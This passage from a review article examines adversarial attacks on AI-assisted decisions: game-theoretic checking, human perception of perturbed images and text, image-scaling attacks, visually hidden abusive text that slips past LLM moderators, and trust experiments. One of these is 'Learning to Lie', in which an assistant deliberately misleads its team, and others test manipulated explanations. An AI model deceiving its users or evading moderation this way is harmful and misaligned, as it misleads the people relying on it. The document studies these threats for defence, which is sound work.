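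A client who reasons like this would check more carefully when the consultant would gain most from a lapse. On a task that both sides know is the last, for example, the strategic consultant no longer has a reputation to protect. Fan and colleagues' simulated person does the opposite and checks least after a run of good answers.

In a simple hypothetical game, unpredictable checking can stop an attacker from gaining by choosing when to attack. Suppose the user loses 1 by checking a task and 20 from an unnoticed attack, and a check always catches an attack. The attacker gains 10 from an unnoticed attack and loses 30 when caught. If the user checks a random 25% of tasks, the attacker's expected gain is 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 30 = 0, whichever task it attacks. If the attacker targets 5% of tasks, a check saves the user 0.05 × 20 = 1 on average, which equals the loss from checking. Neither side can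 then do better by changing only its own behaviour, so the game is in equilibrium.

There is still little research on games between attackers and teams of people and models. *The Game-Theoretic Symbiosis of Trust and AI in Networked Systems* (2024) covers trust and adversaries in general but does not model a person who takes a model's advice. *The Confidence Game* (2026) is more relevant because it addresses strategic miscalibration, or confidence that does not match accuracy, when people delegate tasks to AI.

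Related models treat the person's attention as the target. In an informational denial-of-service attack, the attacker sends many fake attacks so that security staff have too little attention left for the real one. *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks* (2021) models this mathematically and finds cases where inspecting a few selected alerts carefully works better than dividing attention among all of them. The proposed defence makes some alerts less noticeable, but staff may then overlook a real attack among them. *RADAMS* (2021) extends the approach with a learning algorithm that adjusts how it manages alerts as the operator responds. It incorporates psychological findings, including the Yerkes-Dodson law, which holds that people perform best under moderate stress.

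### Defences and their evidence

Fan and colleagues propose several defences against attackers who exploit trust. One is randomised cross-checks. A car, for example, could compare its camera images with map data at unpredictable moments, which would make it harder for an attacker to predict when an altered sign will go unchecked. The hypothetical game above gives a reason to expect this to help if the attacker can't alter both sources. The paper also suggests letting users ask for explanations, detecting unusual patterns of interaction, and hiding signals of how much a user relies on the model. Fan and colleagues present all of these as future work and test none of them, even in their own simulation.

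*Adjust for Trust* (2025) offers better evidence for a different approach, in which the assistant gives supporting explanations when the user's trust is low and arguments against its own advice when trust is high. In tests with laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses, this cut inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and raised decision accuracy by up to 20%. Inserting pauses at chosen moments also reduced over-reliance. The tests did not include an attacker, but someone who controlled the explanations could use the same method to reassure users when they should be suspicious.

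Every check also takes time, and Fan and colleagues note that too many warnings could make users needlessly sceptical of a model that helps them. The simulation could have measured this trade-off by penalising each check and counting how often users reject correct advice.

### What a simulation can settle

In Fan and colleagues' simulation, two spaced attacks can do more damage than two in a row if reliance survives the first error or recovers before the second. More attacks can do less damage if errors lead people to stop relying on the model. Changing one assumption at a time, such as the threshold or α, shows how much each conclusion depends on it.

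The simulation can't show that people behave this way. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed update rule is a simplification, and they list an "unrealistic linear modeling method" among the weaknesses of current approaches. They chose the ratings of 0.3 and 0.7 to keep the runs consistent, and did not measure how much a visible error lowers trust or how many correct answers restore it. Estimating these effects requires experiments in which real people see a model fail at different points in a series of decisions.

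## Experiments on whether altered images and text fool people

The simulations above assume that an attacker can mislead the model but not the person's own judgement of the input. Researchers have tested this assumption by showing people the altered images and texts that make models fail. Their experiments test whether an alteration changes what people think they are looking at and, separately, whether people notice it. Someone may notice a strange grain on a photograph of a frog and still call it a frog, or see nothing odd and lean slightly towards the wrong answer.

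### How researchers measure perception

People who have time to look at a clear photograph of a cat almost always call it a cat, so a weak influence from a perturbation would not show in their answers. Experimenters therefore make the task harder. They may show the image for less than a tenth of a second and follow it with a masking image, usually a random high-contrast pattern, which interrupts the viewer's processing of the first image. They may also use forced choice, where participants must pick one of a few answers and cannot say "I don't know". Experimenters then measure how far the responses depart from chance, which is 50% with two possible answers and about 11% with nine.

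Measuring whether people notice an alteration needs more care, because a person who calls every image altered will spot 100% of the altered ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate a person's sensitivity from their readiness to say yes, therefore needs two numbers. The hit rate is the share of altered images that the person calls altered. The false-alarm rate is the share of untouched images that the person calls altered. They combine into a measure called d′ (d-prime):

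d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% sits at 0, 60% at about 0.253 and 40% at about −0.253. A person with 60% hits and 40% false alarms has a d′ of 0.253 − (−0.253), or about 0.51. A d′ of 0 means the person can't tell altered images from unaltered ones. A person with 80% hits and 63% false alarms also has a d′ of about 0.51. This person spots more altered images only because they flag more images of both kinds.

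### Images shown for 63 milliseconds

Most later work builds on an experiment that Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). An image perturbation computed to mislead one neural network (the kind of program behind most modern image classifiers) often misleads other networks too, and the researchers tested whether it would also mislead people. They computed each perturbation against ten networks at once, after adding to each network a layer that blurs the image roughly as the eye does away from the centre of gaze.

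The 38 participants sat in a dimly lit room and saw each image for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions. Ten random masks of 20 milliseconds each followed, and participants then had a little over two seconds to press one of two buttons. The three image groups were cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. Each pixel value could change by at most 32/255, four times the common limit of 8/255. The change was visible but small enough that viewers without a time limit generally still named the original object.

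To check that the perturbation did more than add noise, Elsayed and colleagues also showed images with the same perturbation flipped upside down, which keeps the amount of noise but breaks its match with the picture. On two networks not used to compute the perturbations, the attacks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, while the flipped versions changed fewer than 1.5% of the answers.

People also made more mistakes on the adversarial images, but far fewer than the networks did. Some participants worked with more than one group of images, which gives 91 sets of results. Accuracy was lower on adversarial images than on clean ones in 69 of them, and lower than on images with flipped perturbations in 61. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), a later article by several of the same researchers, reports the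 size of the effect. Its first experiment has the same design and numbers of participants, so the data are probably the same. Adversarial images raised the error rate by an estimated 4 to 9 percentage points over the flipped control.

The perturbation might have raised the error rate only by hiding useful parts of the picture, so Elsayed and colleagues added a "false" condition in which every possible answer was wrong. For example, a participant might see an aeroplane that the researchers had perturbed towards "dog", this time with a budget of 40/255, and have to press "cat" or "dog". If the perturbation had no effect, people would choose the targeted answer half the time. They chose it significantly more often in all three groups, most often for spiders and snakes and least often for vegetables. Elsayed and colleagues plot these shares but don't give the figures in their main text.

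In the "false" condition, people answered faster in the groups where the bias was stronger. The reported correlation of −1 between bias and response time rests on only three points, one for each group. The comparison of individual answers is more convincing, because the bias was significant among quick answers but not among slow ones. When the right answer was available, people tended to take longer over adversarial images than over the controls, though only two of those comparisons were significant. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that a perturbation makes people more confident when no real cat or dog competes with it, and less confident when one does.

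Veerabadran and colleagues tested 50 new participants with no time limit and found error rates of 13.5% on adversarial pictures of cats and dogs and 8.9% on the flipped control. They concede that some of the original effect may therefore have occurred because the perturbation covered important parts of the image. This is plausible, since a perturbation of 32/255 can blur an outline.

### Guessing the machine's answer

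In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to predict what a machine had mistaken an image for. Many of the images were patterns that look meaningless but that a network confidently labels as, say, a bagel. In the first of eight experiments, participants saw each pattern with the machine's label and a random one, and picked the machine's label 74% of the time. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a surprisingly reliable guide to machine errors.

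Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and disagreed. Their objection is mainly about the measure. Zhou and Firestone reported the share of participants who agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. When there are 48 possible labels, a guesser matches the machine on one image in 48 on average, so matching it on two of the 48 images was enough to count. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that 45% of a group of blindfolded participants would pass this test. The average share of images on which people agreed with the machine looks much less impressive:

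| Task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns: machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Patterns: machine's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Patterns: guess the machine's label out of 48 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Patterns: say what the image is, 48 labels | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Coloured static: match a label to one of 8 images | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
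| Altered handwritten digits, 9 answers | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with one altered corner | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| 3D objects with altered surfaces | 83% | 60% | 50% |

None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments agreed with the machine on even half of the images.

In one of their new experiments, Dujmović and colleagues chose wrong labels that shared an obvious feature with the image. For example, a pattern with a glowing orange curve, which the network called a volcano, came with the alternatives lighter, missile and table lamp. Agreement with the network fell to 28.5%, from 49.8% with randomly chosen alternatives, where chance was 25%. People seem to use colour and shape to rule out unlikely labels, while the network was more than 99% confident in one label out of a thousand.

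The row on handwritten digits is more relevant to security, because an attacker who alters a sign or a cheque also starts from something people can read. People guessed the machine's mistake on 16% of those digits, only 5 points above chance. Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could guess the machine's label when an attack makes thousands of tiny changes across a whole photograph. Their participants also knew that the machine had made an error, but a person checking a model's output usually doesn't know whether it has.

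### Small changes without a time limit

The other experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and used budgets from 2/255 to 16/255, which are typical of attacks on models. About 390 people took part in each. In the most carefully controlled one, each participant saw two copies of the same photograph, such as an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". The researchers sometimes asked which copy looked more like a cat and sometimes which looked more like a truck. A participant could not score above chance by always picking the noisier copy, because the correct choice depended on the question.

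At a perturbation budget of 2/255, people chose the copy that the perturbation favoured on 52% of trials. A network that was not used to compute the perturbations did so on 85.3%. If a viewer picks up the signal on some share of trials, s, and guesses on the rest, the expected score is 0.5 + s/2. Under that assumption, people picked up the signal on 4% of trials and the network on about 71%. Averaged over all four budgets, people chose the favoured copy about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance, and the bias grew with the budget.

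The bias was small, but it was significant for every target category, disappeared when the data were shuffled, and was not caused by a handful of odd images. Two of the researchers report in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. Participants made relatively few errors when classifying single adversarial images, even at a perturbation size of 16/255.

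Veerabadran and colleagues worry that someone could use the effect at scale, for example to make a politician's photograph seem less trustworthy. They did not test this, and their measurements concern categories such as cat and truck. The worry has some basis, because a shift of two percentage points would change 20,000 of a million forced choices. But people browsing the news don't have to choose between two nearly identical copies of a photograph, and the forced choice made the effect measurable.

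Participants clearly preferred perturbations from a self-attention network, which compares distant parts of an image, over those from a convolutional network, which applies small local filters. The self-attention network relied more on shape, as people do, and its perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely. An attacker might therefore influence people more strongly by using a network that classifies images more as people do.

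### Networks trained to resist attack

Adversarial training teaches a network to label perturbed images correctly, so fooling it takes a larger and more meaningful change than fooling an ordinary network. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used adversarially trained networks to design perturbations and showed the perturbed images to online participants for 200 milliseconds without a mask. Participants chose among nine categories, such as dog, frog and crab.

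Perturbations from an ordinary network hardly affected people's answers. With perturbations from an adversarially trained network, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category, compared with 89% for random guessing, so the original category had almost no influence on what people chose. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, against a chance level of 11%. Mixing in a real picture from the target category, with the change kept within the same size limit, had no measurable effect, which shows that a change of this size does not work unless a network designs it. The disruption stayed about the same at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds.

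This effect is far larger than the others, but so is the change to the image. Gaziv and colleagues used a different budget, the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. It limits the total change and lets some values change a lot if others change little. Their largest budget was 30, in images with 150,528 values. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an even spread would change each value by

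30 / √150,528 ≈ 0.077

or about 20 steps out of 255. Changing every value by 8 steps would use up only about 12 of the 30. The comparison is rough because the real changes are not evenly spread, but the budget is clearly well above those that Veerabadran and colleagues used. The networks were also more sensitive than people, who needed about twice as large a perturbation for the same disruption.

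It is also unclear whether these images fool people or have become pictures of something else. Elsayed and colleagues' viewers still saw the original object when they had unlimited time, which suggests that the images did fool people who saw them briefly. Gaziv and colleagues found no such recovery between 100 and 800 milliseconds, but 800 milliseconds is still a short look. If careful viewers also see a bird, then "bird" is arguably the right label. The distinction matters little to a victim who sees the same wrong answer as the software, because the victim can no longer catch the error. But an attacker who is free to change an image that much could also edit it by hand, as someone might repaint a 45 sign to read 75.

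### Whether people notice the perturbation

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tested how visible the usual budgets are. They recruited 330 people online and showed each of them 50 pictures of birds, made up of ten photographs in five versions: untouched, and perturbed at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. For each picture, participants said whether it had been altered. The table sets their answers beside the accuracy of two versions of the same network, one with ordinary training and one with a form of adversarial training, when identifying 200 species of bird:

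| Budget (ε) | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training | Altered images that people spotted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (untouched) | 76.9% | 60.7% | not applicable |
| 1/255 | 0.05% | 51.4% | very few |
| 2/255 | 0.00% | 42.5% | few |
| 4/255 | 0.01% | 26.7% | more than half |
| 8/255 | 0.00% | 7.8% | over 80% |

A change of a single brightness step (1/255) makes the ordinary network get nearly every answer wrong, so an attacker has no reason to risk being noticed. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that the smallest perturbations are the most dangerous when a person is watching. After adversarial training, the network still gets about half of the birds right at 1/255, and by the time the attack has cut its accuracy below 10%, most people who are looking for alterations can see them. Adversarial training and human inspection of the inputs therefore work better together than either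 does alone.

The experiment probably overstates what people would notice at work. Participants knew that some images were altered, had seen examples beforehand, and saw each photograph in several versions, which they could compare from memory. Four out of five images were altered, which may also have encouraged people to say yes. A hit rate of 80% can reflect good or poor detection, depending on the false-alarm rate. With 10% false alarms, d′ would be about 2.1, and with 63% it would be 0.51, as in the worked example. Redgrave and Czajka plot how often people called untouched images altered, but they draw conclusions from the hit rates and do not calculate d′.

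*Image Scaling Attack Simulation* (Kelly, Flanery and Chamon, 2024) measured how well people detect image-scaling attacks with and without a warning. Such an attack hides one picture inside a larger one, so that a person sees a dog while software that shrinks the image before using it receives a cat. The 78 participants, mostly computer science students, had to explain why a colleague's classifier of cats and dogs performed badly. They saw some of the training images, all altered in a way that left exaggerated traces. On average they ranked the training images as the most likely problem, but only two people said that somebody had tampered with them, and another five mentioned noise. When asked afterwards, nearly half claimed to have considered an attack, which suggests that people's memories of their own suspicions are unreliable.

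Kelly and colleagues then explained the attack and gave participants a quiz with altered and untouched images. On average, participants flagged 57.29% of the altered images and 37.11% of the untouched ones. By the formula above, this gives a d′ of about 0.51, so even informed viewers did only a little better than chance. A reviewer with these rates who checked 10,000 training images, 100 of them altered, would flag about 57 altered images and 3,674 untouched ones. People who had only just learned of the attack had more hits than those who already knew of it, but also more false alarms, so some of their extra hits came from being more suspicious of all images.

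### Altered text

Text has no equivalent of changing an image by one brightness step, because even a single replaced word is visible to readers. Altered text is therefore judged by whether it keeps its meaning and sounds natural. *How Do Humans Perceive Adversarial Text?* (Dyrmishi et al., 2023) tested this with 378 people, using nine published methods of replacing words to mislead a classifier. According to *The Limits of Adversarial Text Attacks*, a summary by one of the researchers, people correctly understood the original intent of about 72% of the altered texts and nearly 89% of the originals. More than 60% judged the altered texts to be computer-generated, compared with 21% for the originals. People who tried to point out the changed words found about half of them.

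Treating the 60% as hits and the 21% as false alarms gives a d′ of about 1.1, twice the figure for image scaling. The comparison is rough because people were judging whether a computer had written the text, not whether an attacker had changed it. The loss of meaning also hurts the attacker, since a scam message that gets past a filter is of little use if its offer is no longer clear. Clumsy grammar bothered readers less than unclear meaning did. Dyrmishi and colleagues caution that their study predates the spread of large language models, which can reword a message fluently, so today's altered texts may well be harder to spot.

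The attacker sometimes wants people to see the altered content. Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026), in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, studied abusive messages hidden inside harmless text using layout and visual emphasis. A language model that moderates content processes text as a sequence of short chunks and loses much of the visual appearance that a reader sees. The attack succeeds if the moderation system passes the text and the reader still gets the message.

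The human study had two rounds. In the first, 120 people compared pairs of passages and chose the one whose hidden message was easier to recognise. Their choices narrowed 108 styles of presentation to 21. In the second, 250 people read single passages on a phone, said whether they recognised harmful content and typed what they had seen. People recognised the message in over 86% of cases, while automated systems detected fewer than 1%.

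Some participants said they had recognised everything but typed only one or two striking words, and others said they had recognised a part but typed the whole sentence, so the researchers corrected these reports by hand. They also asked separate groups of 122 and 125 people to judge harmless texts after the same warnings, and found false-alarm rates of 2.74% and 3.40%. Combining the 2.74% rate with the 86% gives a d′ of about 3, so guessing and suspicion can explain very little of the result. Because participants knew they were looking for harmful content, Yang and colleagues say the rates apply to attentive readers.

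People's ability to read the input correctly hinders most of the attacks described so far, but this attack depends on it. A human moderator would catch most of these messages, but platforms usually send moderators only the cases that the software scores as uncertain. A message that the software marks as safe with high confidence reaches the public without a moderator seeing it.

### Radiologists and altered scans

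*A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (2021), by a different Zhou and colleagues, tested breast radiologists rather than online volunteers. The researchers used an image-generating program to change the parts of mammograms that matter for the diagnosis. The altered scans made a diagnostic model give the wrong answer in 69.1% of the cases it had previously got right. The five radiologists each spotted between 29% and 71% of the altered scans.

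If the scans that misled the model were as easy to spot as the others, between 0.691 × 0.29 = 20% and 0.691 × 0.71 = 49% of all altered scans would both mislead the model and escape the radiologist's notice. The range between the five specialists is wide, and some of it may reflect how readily each one calls a scan suspicious. The percentages also don't measure whether the radiologist's diagnosis was correct. A radiologist who misses the alteration may still diagnose the scan correctly, or may, like the model, see a tumour that the patient doesn't have.

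Other studies of mammograms use designs that could separate these possibilities. In *High-resolution synthesis of high-density breast mammograms*, two radiologists and a surgical oncologist viewed 180 mammograms, half of them synthetic, and rated on a six-step scale how sure they were that each was real or fake. Graded answers let researchers calculate hits and false alarms at every level of suspicion instead of relying on one cut-off that each reader sets differently. In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, ten radiologists read 720 examinations that researchers had blurred to different degrees, and judged whether each breast had a malignant tumour. The same design with adversarial scans in place of blurred ones would show how often an attack changes the diagnosis.

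### "Imperceptible" as a claim to test

Researchers often rely on a small ε instead of testing whether people notice the change. Elsayed and colleagues point out that an adversarial example is an input designed to cause a mistake, so it need not be imperceptible. Some perturbations are invisible, though. In the field's best-known example, a picture of a panda that a network labels as a gibbon, the change is smaller than one brightness step, so an ordinary image file can't store it. Zhou and Firestone note that changes this small also tend to stop working when the image is rotated or resized slightly, which makes them a poor choice for misleading a camera.

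Whether people notice larger changes depends on the image and on what they have been told. Most of Redgrave and Czajka's participants spotted changes of 4/255 on photographs of birds, the same limit that the 2026 study of biomedical images uses for its main experiments. Such a change might be easier or harder to see on a greyscale scan, which would need to be tested with people who read scans. Without a warning, only two of Kelly and colleagues' 78 participants named tampering, even though the traces were exaggerated.

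Research on text has the same gap. Of 16 earlier studies of text attacks that Dyrmishi and colleagues examined, three involved no human participants, and the others often relied on one to three people who judged narrow questions, such as whether the meaning had survived. A better test would show altered and unaltered inputs to two groups, warn only one group that inputs may be altered, and report hits and false alarms for both. It would also have participants make the decision the attack is meant to change, because a radiologist who misses the alteration still prevents the error if she reads the scan correctly and does not defer to the model.

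## Experiments on trust in wrong or misleading AI advice

Most of the experiments with altered images and text asked people to judge an input on their own. Someone who supervises a model usually also sees its answer, and often its reasons, which can mislead a person who would have judged correctly alone. To study how often people accept wrong outputs, some researchers give people wrong advice and record how they respond, while others leave the advice unchanged and alter the explanation.

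### Measuring trust and reliance

Trust questionnaires differ in their scales and in what they ask about. In their 2026 study, Fan and colleagues collected ratings of individual explanations on a scale from 1 to 7. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason asked participants after each problem how much they trusted the assistant to help with the task in general, on a scale from 0 to 10. A user can doubt one answer and still trust the assistant overall, so the two questions may produce different results.

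In the most informative studies of reliance, participants answer alone, see the model's answer and then give a final answer. Two measures are common:

reliance fraction = final answers that match the model's ÷ all answers

switch fraction = final answers changed to the model's ÷ cases where the person first disagreed with the model

Suppose a model gives a person 20 wrong answers. On eight of them, the person had already made the same mistake alone. On the other 12, the person disagreed at first, then switched to the model's answer three times. The reliance fraction is 11/20, or 55%, and the switch fraction is 3/12, or 25%. An attacker can use the reliance fraction to see how often the wrong answer became the final one, but the switch fraction is a better measure of the advice's effect, because the eight shared mistakes would have happened anyway.

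Studies of over-reliance use the same name for two different measures. Li and Yin count every case where the person's final answer matches the model's wrong answer, which gives 55% in this example. Srinivasan and Thomason count only the cases where the person switched to the model's wrong answer, which gives 25%. Their percentages are therefore not comparable.

In *Adjust for Trust*, people who had just reported more trust in the assistant were more likely to switch to its answer on the next problem. The correlation was between 0.80 and 0.95, depending on the task. However, Srinivasan and Thomason pooled all the answers at each level of trust before calculating it, which hides most of the variation between individuals. A trust rating is therefore a much weaker predictor of what one particular person will do.

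### Errors on easy questions

The experiment in *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust* tested whether people's trust in a model depends on which of its errors they see. Lu and colleagues had 225 online participants identify birds in photographs with help from a model that was 96% accurate on test images. Each participant made 26 identifications, answering alone first each time. The researchers perturbed five of the first 16 photographs so that the model named the wrong bird. They did not alter the last ten, and the model identified all of those correctly.

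The attacks targeted random photographs for some participants and, for others, photographs that people tend to feel sure about. To find the second kind, the researchers had 179 other people identify birds without help and took broad agreement on a photograph as a sign of confidence. They then trained a network on the results to predict whether people would feel sure about a new photograph. The wrong label was either random or the one that the network rated least like the bird in the picture.

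On the last ten photographs, participants who had seen the model fail on easy birds agreed with it less often than those who had seen it fail on random ones (p = 0.031). They also reported less trust, but this difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.07), and the switch fraction did not differ significantly. The choice of wrong label made no clear difference. Lu and colleagues suspect that the differences between birds in the network's representation don't match the differences people see.

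The effect on agreement is small. Lu and colleagues report its size as η² (eta squared), the share of the variation between participants that a factor accounts for. It was 0.021, so the choice of photographs accounts for about 2% of the variation in how often people agreed with the model. For two groups of equal size, η² converts into d, the distance between the group averages in standard deviations:

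d = 2 × √(η² / (1 − η²)) = 2 × √(0.021 / 0.979) ≈ 0.29

By a common rule of thumb, an effect size of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If agreement follows a bell curve, a random person from the group with random attacks would agree with the model more than a random person from the other group about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The p-value is not strong either. A strict correction for testing three main outcomes would require a value below about 0.017.

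It is also unclear whether people rejected more advice. The model was right on all ten of the last photographs, so the reliance fraction there is the share of birds that the participant got right, including those recognised without help. The switch fraction isolates the effect of the advice and showed no reliable difference, but it is noisier because it uses fewer answers.

The experiment compares two ways of choosing targets. It does not show how much an attack reduces trust, because all 225 participants saw five attacks. The result still makes sense. Participants did not learn the correct answers during the experiment, so they could only catch the model's mistakes on birds they knew.

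### An assistant that turns on its team

In the bird experiment an outsider attacked an honest model, whereas in *Learning to Lie* the assistant itself was the attacker. Musaffar and colleagues had 75 university students play 25 rounds of trivia in teams of three. In each round the students answered alone, saw the assistant's answer, discussed the question and divided influence points among themselves and the assistant. The team's score was the number of points given to whoever was right. The points measure trust better than a questionnaire does, because misplaced trust lowers the score.

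The assistant was honest in ten rounds, with 75% accuracy, and could choose to lie in the other 15. When it lied, it supported the wrong answer of the team member with the best record so far, so it never had to introduce an error of its own.

Only the attack planned with a neural network significantly lowered the teams' scores, as the simulations section describes. It also did significantly more damage than the attack planned with a psychological formula (p < 0.05). The formula-based attack may also have lowered scores (p = 0.12), since 12 teams are too few to detect a modest effect. But that result doesn't support the claim in the later conference version's abstract that both attackers "can effectively harm the human team".

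No team played all 25 rounds with an honest assistant, so the researchers measured the damage by comparing the attacked rounds with the same teams' first ten rounds. Fatigue or a change in the difficulty of the questions, which the teams chose themselves, could explain part of the drop in scores. The assistant's strategy may not explain all of the rest, because the assistant was wrong more often once it started lying, and an assistant that made as many errors at random might also have lowered the scores. A third set of teams with such an assistant would have shown how much the strategy added.

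Under the network's attack, the teams gave fewer and fewer points to the assistant's answers as the game went on (p < 0.001), but they did not learn to give more to their best player. Musaffar and colleagues conclude that people learn to distrust a bad assistant only after it has done significant harm. They also expect the attack to be largely ineffective in real use, because it requires immediate feedback on who was right after every decision, which a trivia game provides but most work does not.

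They then asked four language models to divide the points, using the same record of right and wrong answers and the teams' chat logs. All four scored significantly worse in the attacked rounds, so letting another model divide the points would not have protected the team.

An older experiment, *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020), used a similar method. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan trained a neural network to imitate people's choices in simple laboratory tasks, then trained a second program to steer those imitated choices. When they tried the second program on new participants, it could push them towards the target choices. The tasks included picking between options, holding back a response and a trust game played for money. The study is good evidence that attackers can practise on an imitation of a person before they approach a real one. It is weaker evidence about trust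 in a model, because participants had no recommendation to accept or reject.

### Explanations altered to steer decisions

Attackers can also influence people without changing the advice itself. Lakkaraju and Bastani ran the first experiments on this in *"How do I fool you?"* (2020). According to Li and Yin's summary, the experiments showed that hand-made changes to an explanation, such as hiding sensitive features, can mislead people's trust in a model. For instance, an explanation of a lending model might leave out that the model uses the applicant's race.

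Li and Yin automated the process. In four tasks, people judged with a model's help whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, whether a text was biased and whether a text was toxic. The explanations gave each feature, such as education or a particular word, a score for how far it pushed the model towards its answer.

They first recorded the decisions of 272 people and trained a small neural network to predict those decisions from the task, the model's advice and the scores. The network was right 65% to 79% of the time. They then searched for scores that would make the network predict the decision they wanted. The scores still had to add up in favour of the model's actual advice, so that the explanation would not contradict it. This method needs no access to the model that gives the advice.

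Li and Yin wanted to make people's decisions less fair, for example by nudging them to see Black defendants as likely to reoffend and white defendants as unlikely to. About 310 people saw the manipulated scores and about 600 saw ordinary scores from two standard methods, but everyone got the same advice. Li and Yin measured unfairness in two ways, as the gap between groups in false positives (such as predicting that someone will reoffend who doesn't) and as the gap in false negatives. The manipulated scores significantly increased the gap in false positives for income and reoffending, and the gap in false negatives for biased texts. The gap in false positives for toxic texts was only marginally larger (p < 0.1).

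The effect was significant in three of the four tasks, but in three of the eight comparisons, since each task had two measures. It is probably real, because chance alone would rarely produce three significant results in eight. It is not uniform, so an attacker could not count on it for any given task.

Although the manipulated scores changed participants' decisions, those who saw them found them about as transparent, useful and understandable as others found the ordinary scores, and reported similar trust in the model. The effect of the manipulation would not have shown up in questionnaires alone.

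Li and Yin take the ratings to mean that people generally failed to notice anything abnormal. This is plausible, but they did not ask participants to pick out the manipulated explanations. A direct test would show people both manipulated and unmanipulated explanations and count hits and false alarms, as in the studies of altered images.

When Li and Yin used the same method to push people towards the answer most likely to be right, accuracy rose significantly in three of the four tasks.

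### Persuasive explanations for wrong answers

Language models can support a prediction with a written argument instead of numerical feature scores. In 2026, Fan and colleagues studied such arguments with 205 people recruited at a US university and on a site for paid online tasks. Each participant gave ratings for 40 multiple-choice questions in random order. Each question came with an answer and a short explanation, written by a language model and presented as the AI's own. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong.

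The researchers varied the reasoning, evidence, tone and layout of the explanations, and dropped those that another language model had rated least convincing. Participants rated their trust and gave a reason. They could say that they were confident in the answer regardless of the explanation, that the explanation was or wasn't convincing, or that they did or didn't trust AI models.

In about 65% of cases, whether the answer was right or wrong, people gave the explanation as their reason. In these cases, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones. When people relied on their own knowledge instead, average trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. The table shows how the results vary with the reason, the difficulty of the question and its subject:

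| Answers | Trust when right | Trust when wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason given: the explanation | 4.59 | 4.53 | −0.06 |
| Reason given: own knowledge | 5.76 | 4.47 | −1.29 |
| Reason given: trust in AI | 3.98 | 4.03 | +0.05 |
| Easy questions | 4.98 | 3.69 | −1.29 |
| Medium questions | 4.88 | 4.79 | −0.09 |
| Hard questions | 4.53 | 4.73 | +0.20 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 4.76 | 5.10 | +0.34 |
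| Business and management | 4.56 | 5.07 | +0.51 |
| Mathematics and logic | 4.98 | 3.95 | −1.03 |
| Politics and history | 5.00 | 3.71 | −1.29 |
| Social sciences and law | 5.04 | 3.92 | −1.12 |

The most trusted wrong explanations read like sober expert writing, with references or statistics and a neutral tone. Explanations that used flattery or emotional language were generally trusted less. Fan and colleagues rank the combinations of features, and the highest has a gap of +0.91. But the 5,659 ratings of wrong answers were spread over 126 possible combinations, or about 45 ratings for each. With so many small samples, some averages will be high by chance. There is more data behind the broad pattern, that references increase trust and flattery doesn't, than behind the rank of any one combination.

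### What the gap of −0.06 shows

The main result is a trust miscalibration gap of −0.06, with trust at 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones. The explanations kept trust in wrong answers about as high as trust in right ones, but no higher. The paper's introduction describes a positive gap, which the data show only in some groups, such as hard questions and medical ones.

The figure also leaves out about a third of the answers. Weighting the paper's groups by size gives an average trust rating of about 4.4 for wrong answers and 4.8 for right ones, a gap of −0.37. This matches a regression in the paper that covers all the reasons people gave (p < 0.001). Overall, people did trust wrong answers less. Comparing only people who cited the explanation is also risky because they chose their reason after seeing the answer, so a wrong answer can change who ends up in the group.

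Even within that group, the lack of a significant difference (p = 0.253) doesn't prove that trust was equal, because a small or noisy study can miss a real difference. The confidence interval is more useful, and suggests that trust in right answers could have been anywhere from 0.05 points lower to 0.18 points higher than trust in wrong ones. If Fan and colleagues had decided beforehand that differences under a quarter of a point don't matter, this range would support the claim that trust was practically the same. They set no such limit, but the interval is narrow enough to make their reading reasonable for this group.

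The gap also can't show how much the persuasion contributed, because it compares persuasive explanations of wrong answers with explanations of right answers. People may trust a wrong answer on a hard question just as much when the explanation is plain. A better design would pair right and wrong answers with both plain and persuasive explanations. The effect of the attack would then be the difference in trust between persuasive and plain explanations of the same wrong answers.

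Three in four answers were wrong, which is far from ordinary use, and someone who distrusted every answer would have been right 75% of the time. Average trust fell from about 4.9 at the start to 4.5 at the end, so some participants may have become wary of right answers too. People might trust both right and wrong answers more when a model is usually right, so the study could understate the danger. It could also overstate the danger if participants' wariness narrowed the gap between their trust in right and wrong answers.

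Finally, the survey asked participants how much they trusted the explanation, but never had them choose an answer. This is a serious limitation because Li and Yin's participants changed their decisions while their ratings stayed the same. Average ratings can also be misleading. Ten people who all give a rating of 4 have the same average as five who give 1 and five who give 7, but half of the second group is completely convinced.

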